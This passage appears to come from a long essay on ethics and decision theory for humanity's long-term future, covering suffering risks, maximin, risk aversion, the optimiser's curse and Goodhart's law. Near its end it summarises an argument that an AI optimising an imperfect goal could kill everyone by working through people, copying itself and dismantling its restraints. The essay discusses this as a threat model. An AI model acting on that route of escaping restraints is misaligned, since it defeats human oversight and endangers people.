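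Another asymmetry concerns the creation of new lives. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, Anthony DiGiovanni describes the view that creating a life with more suffering than happiness is bad, while creating a happy life is at best neutral. People who hold this view can care as much as anyone about the happiness of those who already exist. But nearly everyone in a great future would be a new person, so on this view a great future has little value to weigh against the risk of a terrible one. MacAskill rejects the view in a 2022 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. He asks why, if it is bad to create a person who will live for ten years in extreme torment, it isn't good to create one whose every day is as good as the best day of your life. Popper would presumably answer that nobody is waiting for the happy life and appealing for help.

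Simon Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, reaches a similar priority through the ethics of risk. If a driver rushing a badly injured person to hospital slightly endangers pedestrians, this seems right when it gives the patient a good chance of avoiding chronic pain. It would seem wrong if the only aim were to make someone's pleasure more intense. Knutsson calls the extra pleasure a "pure benefit" because it doesn't reduce anything bad, and thinks it especially hard to justify exposing people to extreme harm for such a benefit without their consent. An attempt to fill space with happy people could expose people to harm in this way. Those who suffered if it went terribly wrong would not be the people who would have flourished if it had gone well, so they would have been put at risk with no chance of benefiting.

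This argument is strongest against a civilisation that is already comfortable and wants more. It is weaker when the bold strategy would also cure diseases or end wars, since those are not pure benefits. Avoiding the bold strategy can also impose risks without consent, as strategy C does by leaving everyone exposed to a 40% chance of extinction.

The case for preventing the worst futures first doesn't have to rest on adding up consequences. Vinding argues in *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* that a compassionate general would stop soldiers from torturing people without first working out the effects on the distant future.

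### Suffering that no good can outweigh

Crisp considers a stronger asymmetry, a discontinuity on which no amount of good could outweigh a certain amount of torture. In his central example, an asteroid is heading for Earth and would destroy all sentient life there and prevent it from evolving again. If it misses, the future will contain billions of hours of agony and a great deal of happiness. Quantities this large are hard to compare, so Crisp looks for the smallest amount of suffering that might plausibly outweigh any amount of good. He settles on one hour of severe torture by electric shock, which involves terror, humiliation and despair as well as pain. He finds the view that no quantity of pleasure could compensate for this hour as reasonable as the view that some quantity could. He says the same when friendship, knowledge and great art are added.

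The best-known objection is the spectrum problem. It involves a long series of hours, each very slightly worse than the one before, that begins with the pain of a hangnail and ends with the torture. Enough happiness can outweigh the hangnail. If nothing can outweigh the torture, a tiny change somewhere in the series, such as a slightly higher voltage in one shock, must turn a harm that happiness can outweigh into one that it can't.

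Crisp replies, following the philosopher James Griffin, that somewhere between the pain of a hangnail and the pain of torture, the experience takes on a new quality and becomes agonising. He prefers not to say exactly where agony begins, and compares it to baldness. We can tell clearly bald men from men with thick hair without knowing how many hairs mark the boundary. The comparison shows that a distinction can be real even if nobody can locate its boundary, though it does less to explain why so much should depend on that boundary. Little depends on whether a borderline man counts as bald, but on Crisp's view an hour of borderline agony might matter more than all the happiness in the universe.

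In another objection, the hour of torture is split into 3,600 seconds scattered through an extremely long and happy life. It may be reasonable to choose a painless death over an hour of torture followed by happiness, but it seems a mistake to choose death over occasional seconds of pain. Crisp answers that the seconds add up to the same hour, so people who dismiss them may be failing to grasp the total. He adds that nobody can understand how bad it is to dread the next few minutes of agony by imagining a single moment.

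Crisp also doubts that most people can judge well whether happiness could compensate for torture, because they have never experienced torture. Even people who have suffered extreme pain may not remember how bad it was. The writer Harriet Martineau, who had a uterine tumour, reported in 1844 that her pains vanished so completely that she remembered only that they had happened. This is a reason to distrust confident answers on either side. Crisp accepts that there might also be a good so great that it outweighs any amount of suffering, although he finds this less plausible.

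Someone who gives preventing torture absolute priority over every good would compare risky strategies by how much torture each could be expected to lead to, and would consider happiness only to break an exact tie. Even strategy C would then look worse than certain extinction, because an acceptable future with billions of people would presumably contain some torture.

### A bad enough tail

Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally can still prioritize preventing the worst futures if they are bad enough. Let x be the value of the terrible future in the example, which has been −100 so far. The expected value of A is 38 + 0.05x, and B's is 22 + 0.02x. C has no chance of the terrible future, so its expected value is 12 for any x.

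| Value of the terrible future | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 33 | 20 | 12 | A |
| −500 | 13 | 12 | 12 | A |
| −520 | 12 | 11.6 | 12 | A and C |
| −600 | 8 | 10 | 12 | C |
| −1,000 | −12 | 2 | 12 | C |

If the value of the terrible future, x, is below −520, the optimiser chooses C, as the follower of maximin does. B never has the highest expected value, because it beats A only when x is below about −533, and C beats B whenever x is below −500. B gives up most of the great future and still keeps some of the danger. A depessimiser who only wants to reach an acceptable future would still choose B in every row.

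At −520, the terrible future is 5.2 times as bad as the great one is good. It could have that value because it contains more minds, because its inhabitants suffer more intensely than anyone in the great future flourishes, or because the chooser gives suffering 5.2 times the weight of happiness.

DiGiovanni argues that people who want to reduce future suffering should concentrate on the worst cases instead of removing the last suffering from typical futures. Suppose there is a 99% chance of a typical future with 1 unit of suffering and a 1% chance of a terrible one with 1,000 units. Eliminating all suffering from the typical future would reduce the expected total by 0.99 units. Making the terrible future no worse than the typical one would reduce it by 9.99 units. DiGiovanni adds that later generations will probably be richer and more capable, and may deal with familiar problems such as disease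 and poverty without our help. They can't fix a disaster that has already become permanent.

This case requires that a fairly small number of causes account for much of the expected suffering, and that people today can influence them. If the suffering came from thousands of unrelated causes, there would be no obvious disaster to prevent.

### How a terrible future could come about

Tobias Baumann, who wrote an introduction to s-risks for the Center for Reducing Suffering, worries that technology may give humanity the power to shape the entire universe before people can use that power responsibly. He divides s-risks into intended suffering, suffering that is a side effect of other goals, and suffering in nature that nobody causes. DiGiovanni adopts this classification.

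People have often caused suffering as a side effect of pursuing something else. Slaveholders mostly wanted cheap labour, and people who buy factory-farmed meat want cheap food. A civilisation spread across many star systems might need vast amounts of computation. If the cheapest way to get it involved digital minds that could suffer, their owners might not pay to redesign them. Researchers might also simulate the evolution of life in such detail that the simulated animals felt hunger and fear. Philosophers disagree about whether digital minds could suffer, so these dangers may not be real. But settlers who valued wild nature could cause similar harm to ordinary animals by seeding other planets with life and repeating the predation and disease of Earth's history many times.

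Althaus and Gloor are especially concerned about powerful artificial intelligence that is indifferent to suffering. Even without being cruel, such a system would create suffering minds whenever doing so served its goals even slightly better than the alternatives.

Conflict could give someone a reason to cause suffering deliberately. If only one side in a dispute is compassionate, the other can threaten to create victims unless it gets what it wants. Neither side needs to value the suffering for its own sake, and both may be worse off if the threat is carried out. DiGiovanni notes that rational opponents can usually gain from a settlement, but that well-studied causes of war among humans could also lead advanced artificial intelligences into conflict.

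Some people enjoy cruelty. Sadism tends to go together with narcissism, psychopathy and a talent for manipulation, so cruel people may be unusually likely to seek and gain power. The belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer is much more common than sadism. If a permanent ruler held that belief and had far more effective means of punishment than any past dictator, they could cause enormous suffering in the name of justice.

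An attempt to build a benevolent artificial intelligence might also fail by giving the system the reverse of an intended goal. DiGiovanni gives a minor example from OpenAI, which tried to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly. Because of a bug, the model learned to produce as much of that text as it could. Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, so a system whose goals are almost right may pose a greater risk of causing suffering than one whose goals are completely wrong.

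### How likely terrible futures are

MacAskill argues in the 80,000 Hours interview that very good futures are much likelier than the very worst ones. He finds little guidance in the history of life because, by his rough estimate, fish account for about 80% of all the years vertebrates have lived, and nobody knows whether a fish's life is good on the whole. He relies more on people's motives. Some people pursue good things because they are good, but very few pursue bad things because they are bad. He finds it much easier to imagine people surviving the main dangers, deliberating for a long time and building something close to the best possible world than to imagine everyone getting together to build the worst one. He also expects that most beings in the far future will be able to control their own circumstances, unlike animals on factory farms. He calls the arguments on this question "pretty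 weak as far as evidence goes", though he finds the one about motives powerful.

The argument about motives is convincing when applied to the worst possible future, but other futures can also be terrible. In many of the cases s-risk writers describe, nobody wants suffering for its own sake, and factory farming shows how much suffering ordinary people can cause while wanting something else. The prediction that most future beings will control their own lives would also be wrong if a small number of owners created vast numbers of digital workers, so it amounts to a hope that this won't happen.

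Althaus and Gloor add that a terrible future could come about in many ways, and that even if each is unlikely, the chance of at least one happening may be substantial. With ten independent dangers at 1% each, that chance is about 9.6%. This is a useful correction for someone who dismisses each scenario separately, but the 1% estimates still need evidence, and a long list of imagined disasters is not evidence. Althaus and Gloor acknowledge that there may also be many ways for happiness to arise by accident, but reply that the things people value are complex, so an indifferent process is more likely to produce severe suffering than anything people would value highly.

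The two sides are closer than they may seem. Althaus and Gloor report that some prominent effective altruists privately expected a million times as much happiness as suffering in the future. They think this expectation is far too confident, given how little anyone knows. But they too expect more happiness than suffering, and plausibly quite a lot more, if the two count equally. Most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely futures with enormous amounts of it, so the typical future looks less promising than the average. DiGiovanni likewise concedes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, that there is no direct evidence for them, and that most intelligent beings have reasons to pursue other goals.

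The choice between strategies depends on how bad a terrible future would be as well as how likely it is. Suppose the chance of a terrible future under A falls below 5%, with the difference going to the empty future. A then has a higher expected value than C as long as the chance of the terrible future multiplied by its badness is less than 26. For C to be the better choice, the terrible future would have to be worse than −2,600 if its chance is 1%, or worse than −26,000 if its chance is 0.1%. Such values are hard to rule out if there is no limit on how bad a future could be.

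It also matters how much attention a danger already gets. When Althaus and Gloor wrote their paper, the Center on Long-Term Risk was the only organisation focused mainly on s-risks. They suspect that people avoid the subject because it is depressing, while work on human survival also appeals to people's wish to protect themselves and their families. If so, the first few researchers may find easy improvements that nobody has looked for, and their work could be worthwhile even if terrible futures are unlikely.

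### The benevolent world-exploder

The philosopher R. N. Smart, in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), objected that Popper's demand to minimise suffering would require mass murder. His example is a ruler with a weapon that can kill the entire human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so if only minimising suffering matters, the ruler has a duty to use the weapon. Smart thought the same reasoning would justify ordinary murder, because a lifetime of toothache and illness is usually worse than a quick stabbing. Knutsson traces the argument back to Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it in Swedish in 1955 against his own view that some evils can't be counterbalanced by goods.

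Popper had two other principles, which Smart summarises as "Tolerate the tolerant" and "No tyranny", and a ruler who kills everybody presumably breaks both. Smart replied that tyranny is wrong because it leads to misery in the long run, and that there is no long run after the explosion. This reply works only if the principles matter only because they prevent misery. Most people would say the ruler has no right to kill them, whatever the effect on total suffering, and a defender of Popper can agree.

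Later writers have built similar protections into their theories. Hayry, in *Exit duty generator*, counts the need for autonomy alongside the need not to suffer. When frustrating some beings' needs less would mean frustrating others' needs more, Hayry calls for a fuller ethical analysis instead of adding up the totals. Knutsson treats the deaths in an involuntary extinction as billions of personal disasters, to be prevented like any other mass death.

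A person who gives suffering extra weight but still values happiness also has a reason to refuse the weapon. Using it would leave an empty future, worth 0 in the example, while strategy C is worth 12 however bad the terrible future is. The answer changes if every available strategy carries a serious risk of horror. If the terrible future is worth −1,200 and the only alternatives to the weapon are A and B, A is worth −22 and B is worth −2, so extinction has the highest expected value. Ordinary utilitarians, who give happiness and suffering equal weight, would have to accept this result if they believed those numbers. Smart's objection therefore applies to all theories based only on total welfare, though it is most damaging to those in which happiness has no value.

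Crisp is more willing than most to accept the conclusion. He thinks it would not be unreasonable to let the asteroid hit, even if you alone could deflect it. He suggests our reluctance may come from a bias towards the way things are. To test this, he asks readers whether they would prevent a new world from coming into existence if it would contain billions of excellent lives and billions of lives of excruciating suffering. Anyone who would prevent it has to explain why our world is different.

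Yet Crisp also concludes that pessimists may agree with optimists that life on Earth should be protected, "for quite different reasons". Other planets probably contain suffering too, and only a surviving civilisation could develop the means to end it, perhaps with probes that destroy life wherever it involves severe suffering. Crisp does not advocate this, and he acknowledges that developing the probes would itself increase the risk of astronomical suffering. He also sees our survival as some evidence against pessimism. If pessimism is true and advanced civilisations tend to discover moral truths, we might have expected one of them to destroy us already.

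Most s-risk writers have a more practical reason not to work against human survival: other people want humanity to survive. In *Risks of astronomical future suffering*, Tomasik (2011) writes that space colonisation would probably increase total suffering, but recommends making it go well if it happens instead of opposing other people's hopes for it. DiGiovanni gives the example of two groups lobbying a government, one for space exploration and one against. If their efforts cancel out, both have wasted resources they could have spent on making exploration safer.

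People who prioritise preventing extinction and people who prioritise preventing extreme suffering can support some of the same projects. Knutsson recommends preventing great wars and improving political institutions, which would reduce both risks. The two groups may disagree about other projects. Althaus and Gloor suggest that disaster shelters could help humanity survive, but that the survivors might rebuild a civilisation with worse values and more dangerous arms races than the present one.

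The three-strategy example shows what a bargain might look like. Suppose engineers find a safeguard for strategy A that turns every terrible outcome into an empty one, but also shifts three percentage points of probability from the great future to an empty one. The expected value of A is now 35. An optimiser who valued the terrible future at −100 gains 2 points, up from 33. Someone who valued it at −600 gains 27 points and now prefers A to C.

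## The case for caution when goals and models may be wrong

The civilisation in the three-strategy example knows exactly how likely each future is and how good it would be. No real civilisation knows this, which gives real civilisations two reasons for caution that don't depend on giving suffering special weight. First, they may have to choose without any probabilities they can trust. Second, if they search for the option with the highest score, errors in the scores will affect which option they choose.

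### Choosing without probabilities

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, needs no probabilities. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the theory behind it in the 1940s for people who must draw conclusions from data without knowing how likely each state of the world is. He compared methods of drawing conclusions by their expected loss in the state where each does worst, and looked for the method with the smallest such loss. Whatever the true state is, that method's expected loss will be no greater than this amount.

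In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their future position in it, and argued that they should reason by maximin. He did not think the rule suited most decisions, but he considered it reasonable when three conditions hold together: the choosers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gaining more than the minimum the rule secures, and the options they reject could have outcomes they could hardly accept.

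The condition about the secure minimum rules out maximin in the three-strategy example. Maximin selects strategy C, which secures only an empty future, and most people care about the difference between an empty future and an acceptable one. Suppose, however, that the civilisation finds a strategy D that is certain to lead to an acceptable future, worth 20. A person who would be content with that future and distrusts the other probabilities now meets all of Rawls's conditions, and has a good reason to choose D even though A still has a higher calculated expected value.

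The philosopher Stephen Gardiner used Rawls's conditions in 2006 to make sense of the precautionary principle, which many environmental treaties contain in some form. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, distinguishes a weak version, in which scientific uncertainty does not excuse a failure to take precautions, from a strong one, in which uncertainty is itself a reason to take them. Critics of the strong version find it vague and poorly justified. They also point out that it focuses attention on one kind of worst case, even though precautions carry their own risks. Gardiner's narrower "core" principle calls for maximin only where Rawls's conditions hold and the outcomes considered are realistic.

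If precaution didn't require a realistic threat, someone could oppose any action, or inaction, by imagining a disaster that might follow from it. According to Hopster, who studies decisions under climate uncertainty, everyone who works on the precautionary principle seems to agree on this requirement. But calling a threat realistic is a rough judgement of probability, and the principle is meant for people who can't judge probabilities. The requirement makes sense for them only if they can tell that a threat's probability is not negligible without being able to say how large it is. That is often the case with new technologies, though people will disagree about borderline threats.

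*There is no core to precaution* argues that no single rule captures what cautious people do. Its examples come from navigation. A crew in fog might slow down, post a lookout and keep well away from rocks, and they can see why each measure makes sense without comparing worst cases. A civilisation could be cautious in the same piecemeal way, for instance by taking reversible steps and testing them on a small scale first.

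Hans Jonas reached a similar position on moral grounds. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (first published in German in 1979), he argued that modern technology affects the whole world for generations, and that people's power to cause these effects exceeds their ability to predict them. He concluded that in such cases people should give more heed to the prophecy of doom than to the prophecy of bliss. He held that people may gamble with their own lives but have no right to gamble with the existence of humanity. He thought an enormous gamble might be justified to escape a great evil, but not to win a great good that people could live without.

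This counts against strategy A if the civilisation is already doing tolerably well, but it helps less in choosing between B and C. The gloomy prophecy for B is a 2% chance of endless misery, and for C it is a 40% chance of extinction, the outcome Jonas most wanted to prevent. Most large decisions about technology have gloomy prophecies on both sides, so anyone who wants to heed the worse one still has to ask how bad and how likely each is.

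### Where maximin goes wrong

In 1975 the economist John Harsanyi criticised Rawls's use of maximin with an example about jobs. You live in New York and can take a tedious, badly paid job there or an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job you have to fly, with a very small chance that the plane will crash. If the New York job carries no risk of death, maximin selects it, no matter how dull the job is or how safe the airline. Harsanyi objected that a person who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome of every option were practically certain.

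In another of Harsanyi's examples, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer and would gain only a few months. A doctor who always helps whoever is worst off would treat the cancer patient. Harsanyi meant this as an objection to Rawls's principles of justice, but a similar objection applies to choosing among possible futures. A civilisation that cared only about its worst possible future might devote all its resources to making that future slightly less bad, even if the same effort could make a good future much more likely.

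Rawls answered that maximin was meant for choosing the basic institutions of a society, not for everyday decisions. The job example fails the conditions for using maximin because airlines publish their safety records and most people care a good deal about having an interesting job. Harsanyi's examples therefore refute maximin as a general rule but not the restricted version.

Harsanyi preferred to maximise expected value even under ignorance, using whatever probabilities the chooser finds most plausible. Someone with no information might give every possible outcome the same chance. In the three-strategy example, A and B would then both have an expected value of 5, because each can lead to any of the four futures, and C would have an expected value of 10. But if people divide the terrible future into two kinds, tyranny and torment, each worth −100, the expected value of A and B falls to −16,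 even though nobody has learned anything new about the world. Equal probabilities are therefore not a neutral starting point, because they depend on how people list the outcomes.

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom makes a different objection to maximin. Nobody can reduce the risk of extinction to zero. For example, a change in the physical state of empty space might have begun in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and could reach Earth at any moment, destroying everything. Since every choice could end in extinction, a follower of maximin must pick whichever option would be best if extinction were near. Everyone would then party as if there were no tomorrow, which Bostrom takes as a reason to reject the rule.

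Gardiner could set aside the change in empty space as unrealistic, but not nuclear war or an engineered plague. As long as extinction remains a realistic possibility under every available strategy, a prudent strategy differs from a reckless one in how likely it makes extinction, and maximin does not take that probability into account.

### Giving the worse outcomes more weight

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* identifies two attitudes that could lead someone to focus on bad outcomes. One is ambiguity aversion, which means acting as if the probabilities were unfavourable when nobody knows exactly what they are. The other is risk avoidance, which means giving worse outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are known. Bostrom's objection doesn't apply to risk avoidance, because risk avoidance doesn't require ignoring probabilities.

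Buchak has worked out a theory of this attitude, called risk-weighted expected utility. The calculation starts from the worst outcome an option could have and adds each possible improvement. To get the ordinary expected value, the chooser multiplies each improvement by the probability p of doing at least that well. A risk-averse chooser multiplies it by a smaller number, r(p), such as the square of p. For strategy A the sum is

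−100 + 100 × r(0.95) + 20 × r(0.70) + 80 × r(0.30).

There is a 95% chance of escaping the terrible future and gaining at least 100 points, a 70% chance of gaining at least 20 more, and a 30% chance of gaining the last 80. The sum is the familiar 33 if r(p) = p, and about 7 if r(p) = p². The next table uses r(p) = pᵏ, where a higher k means more aversion to risk.

| Exponent k | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C | Highest |
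|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (expected value) | 33 | 20 | 12 | A |
| 1.5 | 17.5 | 15.0 | 9.3 | A |
| 2 | 7.3 | 12.4 | 7.2 | B |
| 3 | −5.2 | 8.7 | 4.3 | B |
| 6 | −24.1 | −0.8 | 0.9 | C |

A moderately risk-averse person, with an exponent between about 1.7 and 5.2, ranks the careful strategy B first. This person still cares about every outcome, including the great one, unlike someone who only wants to stay above a minimum.

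Buchak illustrates the attitude with a choice of career. A successful musician's life is worth 10 to you, a successful lawyer's life is worth 1, and failure at either is worth nothing. You have a 10% chance of succeeding in music and a 99% chance of succeeding in law. Music has an expected value of 1, and law has 0.99. If you square the probabilities, music's value falls to 0.1 and law's to 0.98. Buchak considers both choices reasonable because nothing proves that people should care more about the worst case than about the best case, or the reverse.

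But some attitudes are too cautious to be reasonable. According to *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2024), Buchak puts the limit somewhere near caring five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half. That corresponds to an exponent of about 2.6 in the table, which selects B. To prefer C, somebody would have to care more than 35 times as much about the worse half.

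Risk attitudes matter most when people can make a choice only once. A person might reasonably prefer a certain $4 to a coin flip for $10 or nothing. Over a thousand flips, though, the average payout would almost certainly be close to $5, and hardly anyone would choose the $4 each time. Humanity has only one long-term future, so it can't count on good and bad luck to even out.

People in the future may not share our willingness to take risks. Buchak argues that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most risk-averse attitude that is reasonable, so that they can't fairly accuse us of recklessness. On climate policy, Buchak therefore accepts limits on human activity that require great sacrifice, even to reduce a fairly small risk of disaster. This approach often resembles the strong precautionary principle, but it allows a risk when avoiding it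 would require too great a sacrifice.

### Whether risk aversion favours extinction

In the table, strategy A is worth −5.2 at an exponent of 3, which is less than a certain, painless extinction at 0. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) found that this can happen with numbers many longtermists would accept, and with less risk aversion.

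In Pettigrew's model, a donor can keep some money, give it to a Happy Future Fund that reduces the risk of extinction, or give it to a Quiet End Foundation that works towards a peaceful end to humanity. Value is measured in years of extraordinarily good human life. A long happy future, with ten billion people for a billion years, is worth 10¹⁹ and has a probability of one in 100,000. A long miserable future is worth −10¹⁹ and has a probability of one in ten million. Extinction within a century has a probability of 1% and a value close to zero. Nearly all the remaining probability is for mediocre futures, worth 10¹¹. Either charity can change the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and the other probabilities then rise or fall in proportion.

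The Happy Future Fund has by far the highest expected value. The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, so making both slightly more likely gains about a billion good years of life. An exponent of 1.5 reverses the balance. The happy future's probability of one in 100,000 becomes a weight of about one in 32 million, while the miserable future gets a weight of about 1.5 in ten million, nearly five times as much. For exponents above 1.5, the Quiet End Foundation ranks first, keeping the money second, and the Happy Future Fund last.

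This degree of caution is not extreme. A birdwatcher with an exponent of 1.5 would be about equally happy to see 35 new species for certain or to take an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Pettigrew's result also holds if the risk of extinction is much higher or lower than 1%. It is more sensitive to what makes a future good. If art, knowledge and other achievements made the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable as its pleasure alone, a donor with an exponent of 1.5 would support the Happy Future Fund. A donor with an exponent of 1.6 would not support it even if those achievements made the future eight times as valuable.

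Pettigrew extends the argument to people who are not risk-averse. In Pettigrew's example, a climber leads a group of eight, all on one rope, and must decide whether to go on. Five would accept the danger to reach the summit and three would not. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because a person who chooses for others and might harm them should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, so everyone, even those who are not risk-averse, may have to choose cautiously on their behalf. Pettigrew does not say whether we should accept the conclusion about extinction or take it as a sign that some longtermist assumption is mistaken.

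In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) explain the climber's duty more simply. The leader should not expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. The same principle explains why a doctor may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has agreed to it, whatever that patient's general attitude to risk. It also explains why you may give a friend a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash.

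They add that our choices can affect future people's attitudes to risk. For example, you might have to choose between having a child now, who would grow up timid and face an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and having a different child later, who would grow up bold and have a moderately good life. Whichever child you have, the attitude you were trying to respect implies that you should have made the other choice, because the timid child would favour waiting and the bold child would favour the gamble.

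Mogensen finds a related problem in how the argument combines many people's attitudes to risk. Respecting those attitudes would seem to require applying the risk weights to each person's prospects and then adding up the results. Pettigrew instead adds up everyone's welfare in each possible future and applies the weights to the totals. The two methods can give different results even when everyone has the same attitude. The first method can't be used here, because most people in the happy future would never exist in the other three and so have no prospects that span all four.

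These objections seriously weaken the claim that everyone must be cautious for the sake of future people. They have less force against someone who simply is risk-averse, and for that person the practical reply matters more. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that, at any degree of risk aversion, it is better to turn a miserable future into a mediocre or happy one than into an empty one. A risk-averse donor could therefore work directly against permanent dictatorship, war and factory farming. Ending humanity peacefully would also be very hard, since even the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement expects to fail because not everyone will comply. An attempt that used force could cause the very misery it was meant to prevent.

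### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Even if an optimiser's estimates are all unbiased, the option with the highest estimated value will, on average, turn out worse than its estimate. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the "optimiser's curse" in 2006.

Suppose two strategies are each worth 20, and the estimate for each is independently and equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low. Each estimate is right on average, but there is a 75% chance that at least one is too high. The higher estimate is then 30, and otherwise it is 10, so it averages 25. An optimiser who always picks the strategy with the higher estimate will therefore expect 25 on average but get 20.

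Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof that this is general. Let V stand for an option's estimated value and T for its true value. The winner, by definition, has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best option. Its true value can't be higher than the best option's. Therefore

V(winner) − T(winner) ≥ V(best) − T(best).

If the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, so the average error in the winner's estimate can't be negative. It is usually positive, because an option is more likely to win when its value is overestimated.

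The size of the disappointment depends on how many options there are and how similar they are. If three options are equally good and their estimates have independent errors that follow a bell curve, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 of a standard deviation on average. With ten options, it is too high by 1.54. The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, their *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) changes the average disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 of a standard deviation and puts the chance of choosing the best option at 73%.

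An optimiser whose choice turns out worse than expected has not necessarily chosen badly. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman attributes the problem to an over-optimistic estimate rather than a bad decision. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet, but the optimiser should expect it to turn out worse than estimated.

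The value of bold plans for the long-term future is probably harder to estimate than that of careful ones. Suppose a careful strategy is known to be worth 20, while a bold strategy is really worth 10 but is equally likely to be estimated at 25 or −5. An optimiser who takes the estimates at face value chooses the bold strategy half the time. A wider search makes this mistake more likely. With five such bold strategies and independent errors, at least one will look better than the careful strategy about 97% of the time, so the optimiser will almost always choose a strategy worth 10 over one worth 20.

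Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation of how good such options usually are. Suppose strategies of this kind are worth 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If the errors in A's estimate have a standard deviation of 20, A's estimate of 33 gets one-fifth of the weight and the prior expectation gets the rest, which lowers A to 14.6. If the errors in B's estimate have a standard deviation of only 5, B's estimate of 20 gets four-fifths of the weight, which lowers B to 18. Strategy B now has the higher expected value, so better estimation has made the optimiser more cautious without any aversion to risk.

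This remedy depends on having a sensible prior expectation. A company that evaluates oil fields can check how its earlier estimates turned out, but nobody has a record of civilisations that chose their long-term futures. An optimistic prior would make the bold strategy rank first again.

The curse affects depessimisers too. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) shows that people also overvalue an option when they choose it because its estimate is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 20 and a strategy is really worth 15. If the estimate is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low, then half the time it will be 25 and the strategy will pass. Similarly, someone who ranks possible disasters and works on the one that looks worst will tend to choose one whose danger they have overestimated. A speculative danger, with estimates that vary by many orders of magnitude, is more likely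 than a familiar one to reach the top of the list by mistake.

### When a measure becomes a target

The optimiser's curse arises even if people know what they want and only their estimates are noisy. If they pursue the wrong thing, better estimates won't help. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

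Suppose a government has 100 units of resources. It spends 20 on comfort and 20 on freedom, meaning courts, elections and a free press, and leaves 60 idle. Suppose also that the true value of the society is the square root of the product of comfort and freedom, which starts at 20. The government measures only comfort. As it puts the idle resources to use, comfort rises to 80 and the true value rises to 40, so the measure appears to work. After that, the government can increase comfort only by taking resources from freedom. The true value falls to 30 when comfort reaches 90, to about 10 at 99, and to zero at 100. A government that stopped at 80 would do much better than one that maximised comfort.

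In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examine Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, an extreme form of Goodhart's Law. It is the hypothesis that almost any goal people could specify would lead to human extinction if an agent pursued it far enough. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true, but they present one argument for it, which concerns an artificial agent with unlimited power to optimise.

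The argument has four premises. First, people can't state their values perfectly, because ideas like happiness or being alive are very hard to define in terms of fundamental physics. Second, an agent with an imperfect goal has reason to disrupt its surroundings, since it can use almost anything as a resource. Third, enough disruption would kill everyone, because humans need their bodies and their environment to survive. Fourth, restrictions will not stop a sufficiently powerful agent, which could work through people and organisations, build copies of itself, dismantle whatever restrains it, or do something nobody foresaw.

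An imperfect goal may not be deadly. It might misstate the value of music but correctly include keeping people alive, and an agent that pursued it to the extreme would then have reason to protect them. A defender of the hypothesis would answer that nobody can define "keeping people alive" precisely either, and that a small error in the definition would be enough to make the goal deadly. Even if this is correct, the hypothesis concerns only the limit of extreme optimisation. Kovarik and colleagues don't estimate how much optimisation would be dangerous, and they suspect that any formal model rich enough to test the argument would be too complicated to analyse.

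If the hypothesis is true, it also applies to forms of depessimisation that set no stopping point. An agent that tries to make an acceptable future as probable as possible is still maximising. It could always use more resources to raise that probability, for example from 99.9% to 99.99%, and its definition of "acceptable" would be as imperfect as any other. A satisficing agent that stops once the probability reaches 90% has less reason to take over its surroundings.

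### Machines that assume the worst

Two papers from 2020 made caution about models mathematically precise. Both concern reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns to act in ways that earn it rewards.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that keeps a list of possible models of the world and updates its confidence in each as it gathers evidence. At every step it selects models, starting with the most probable, until they account for more than a fixed share of its confidence, such as 95%. It then finds the plan with the best worst-case result across those models. Sometimes it lets a mentor, who may be human, decide instead, and it does so more often when the mentor seems likely to earn much more reward than its own pessimistic plan.

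The fixed share addresses Bostrom's objection to maximin. Suppose an agent gives 60% of its confidence to a model in which a bold plan scores 0.9 and a cautious one 0.5, 37% to a model in which they score 0.1 and 0.4, and 3% to a model in which everything scores 0. Plain maximin ranks the plans equally, because both score 0 in the worst case. With the fixed share, the agent ignores the 3% model, because the other two already account for 97% of its confidence. It then picks the cautious plan, whose worst score in those two models is 0.4, compared with 0.1 for the bold plan. An agent maximising expected reward would pick the bold plan.

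Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, this agent does at least as well as its mentor, and the chance that it asks the mentor for help falls towards zero. They also prove that, for any event within a chosen class of complexity, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with a probability as high as its designers like, never cause that event unless the mentor has already caused it. The designers don't have to define the event or even think of it in advance, so the agent can avoid disasters that nobody has listed.

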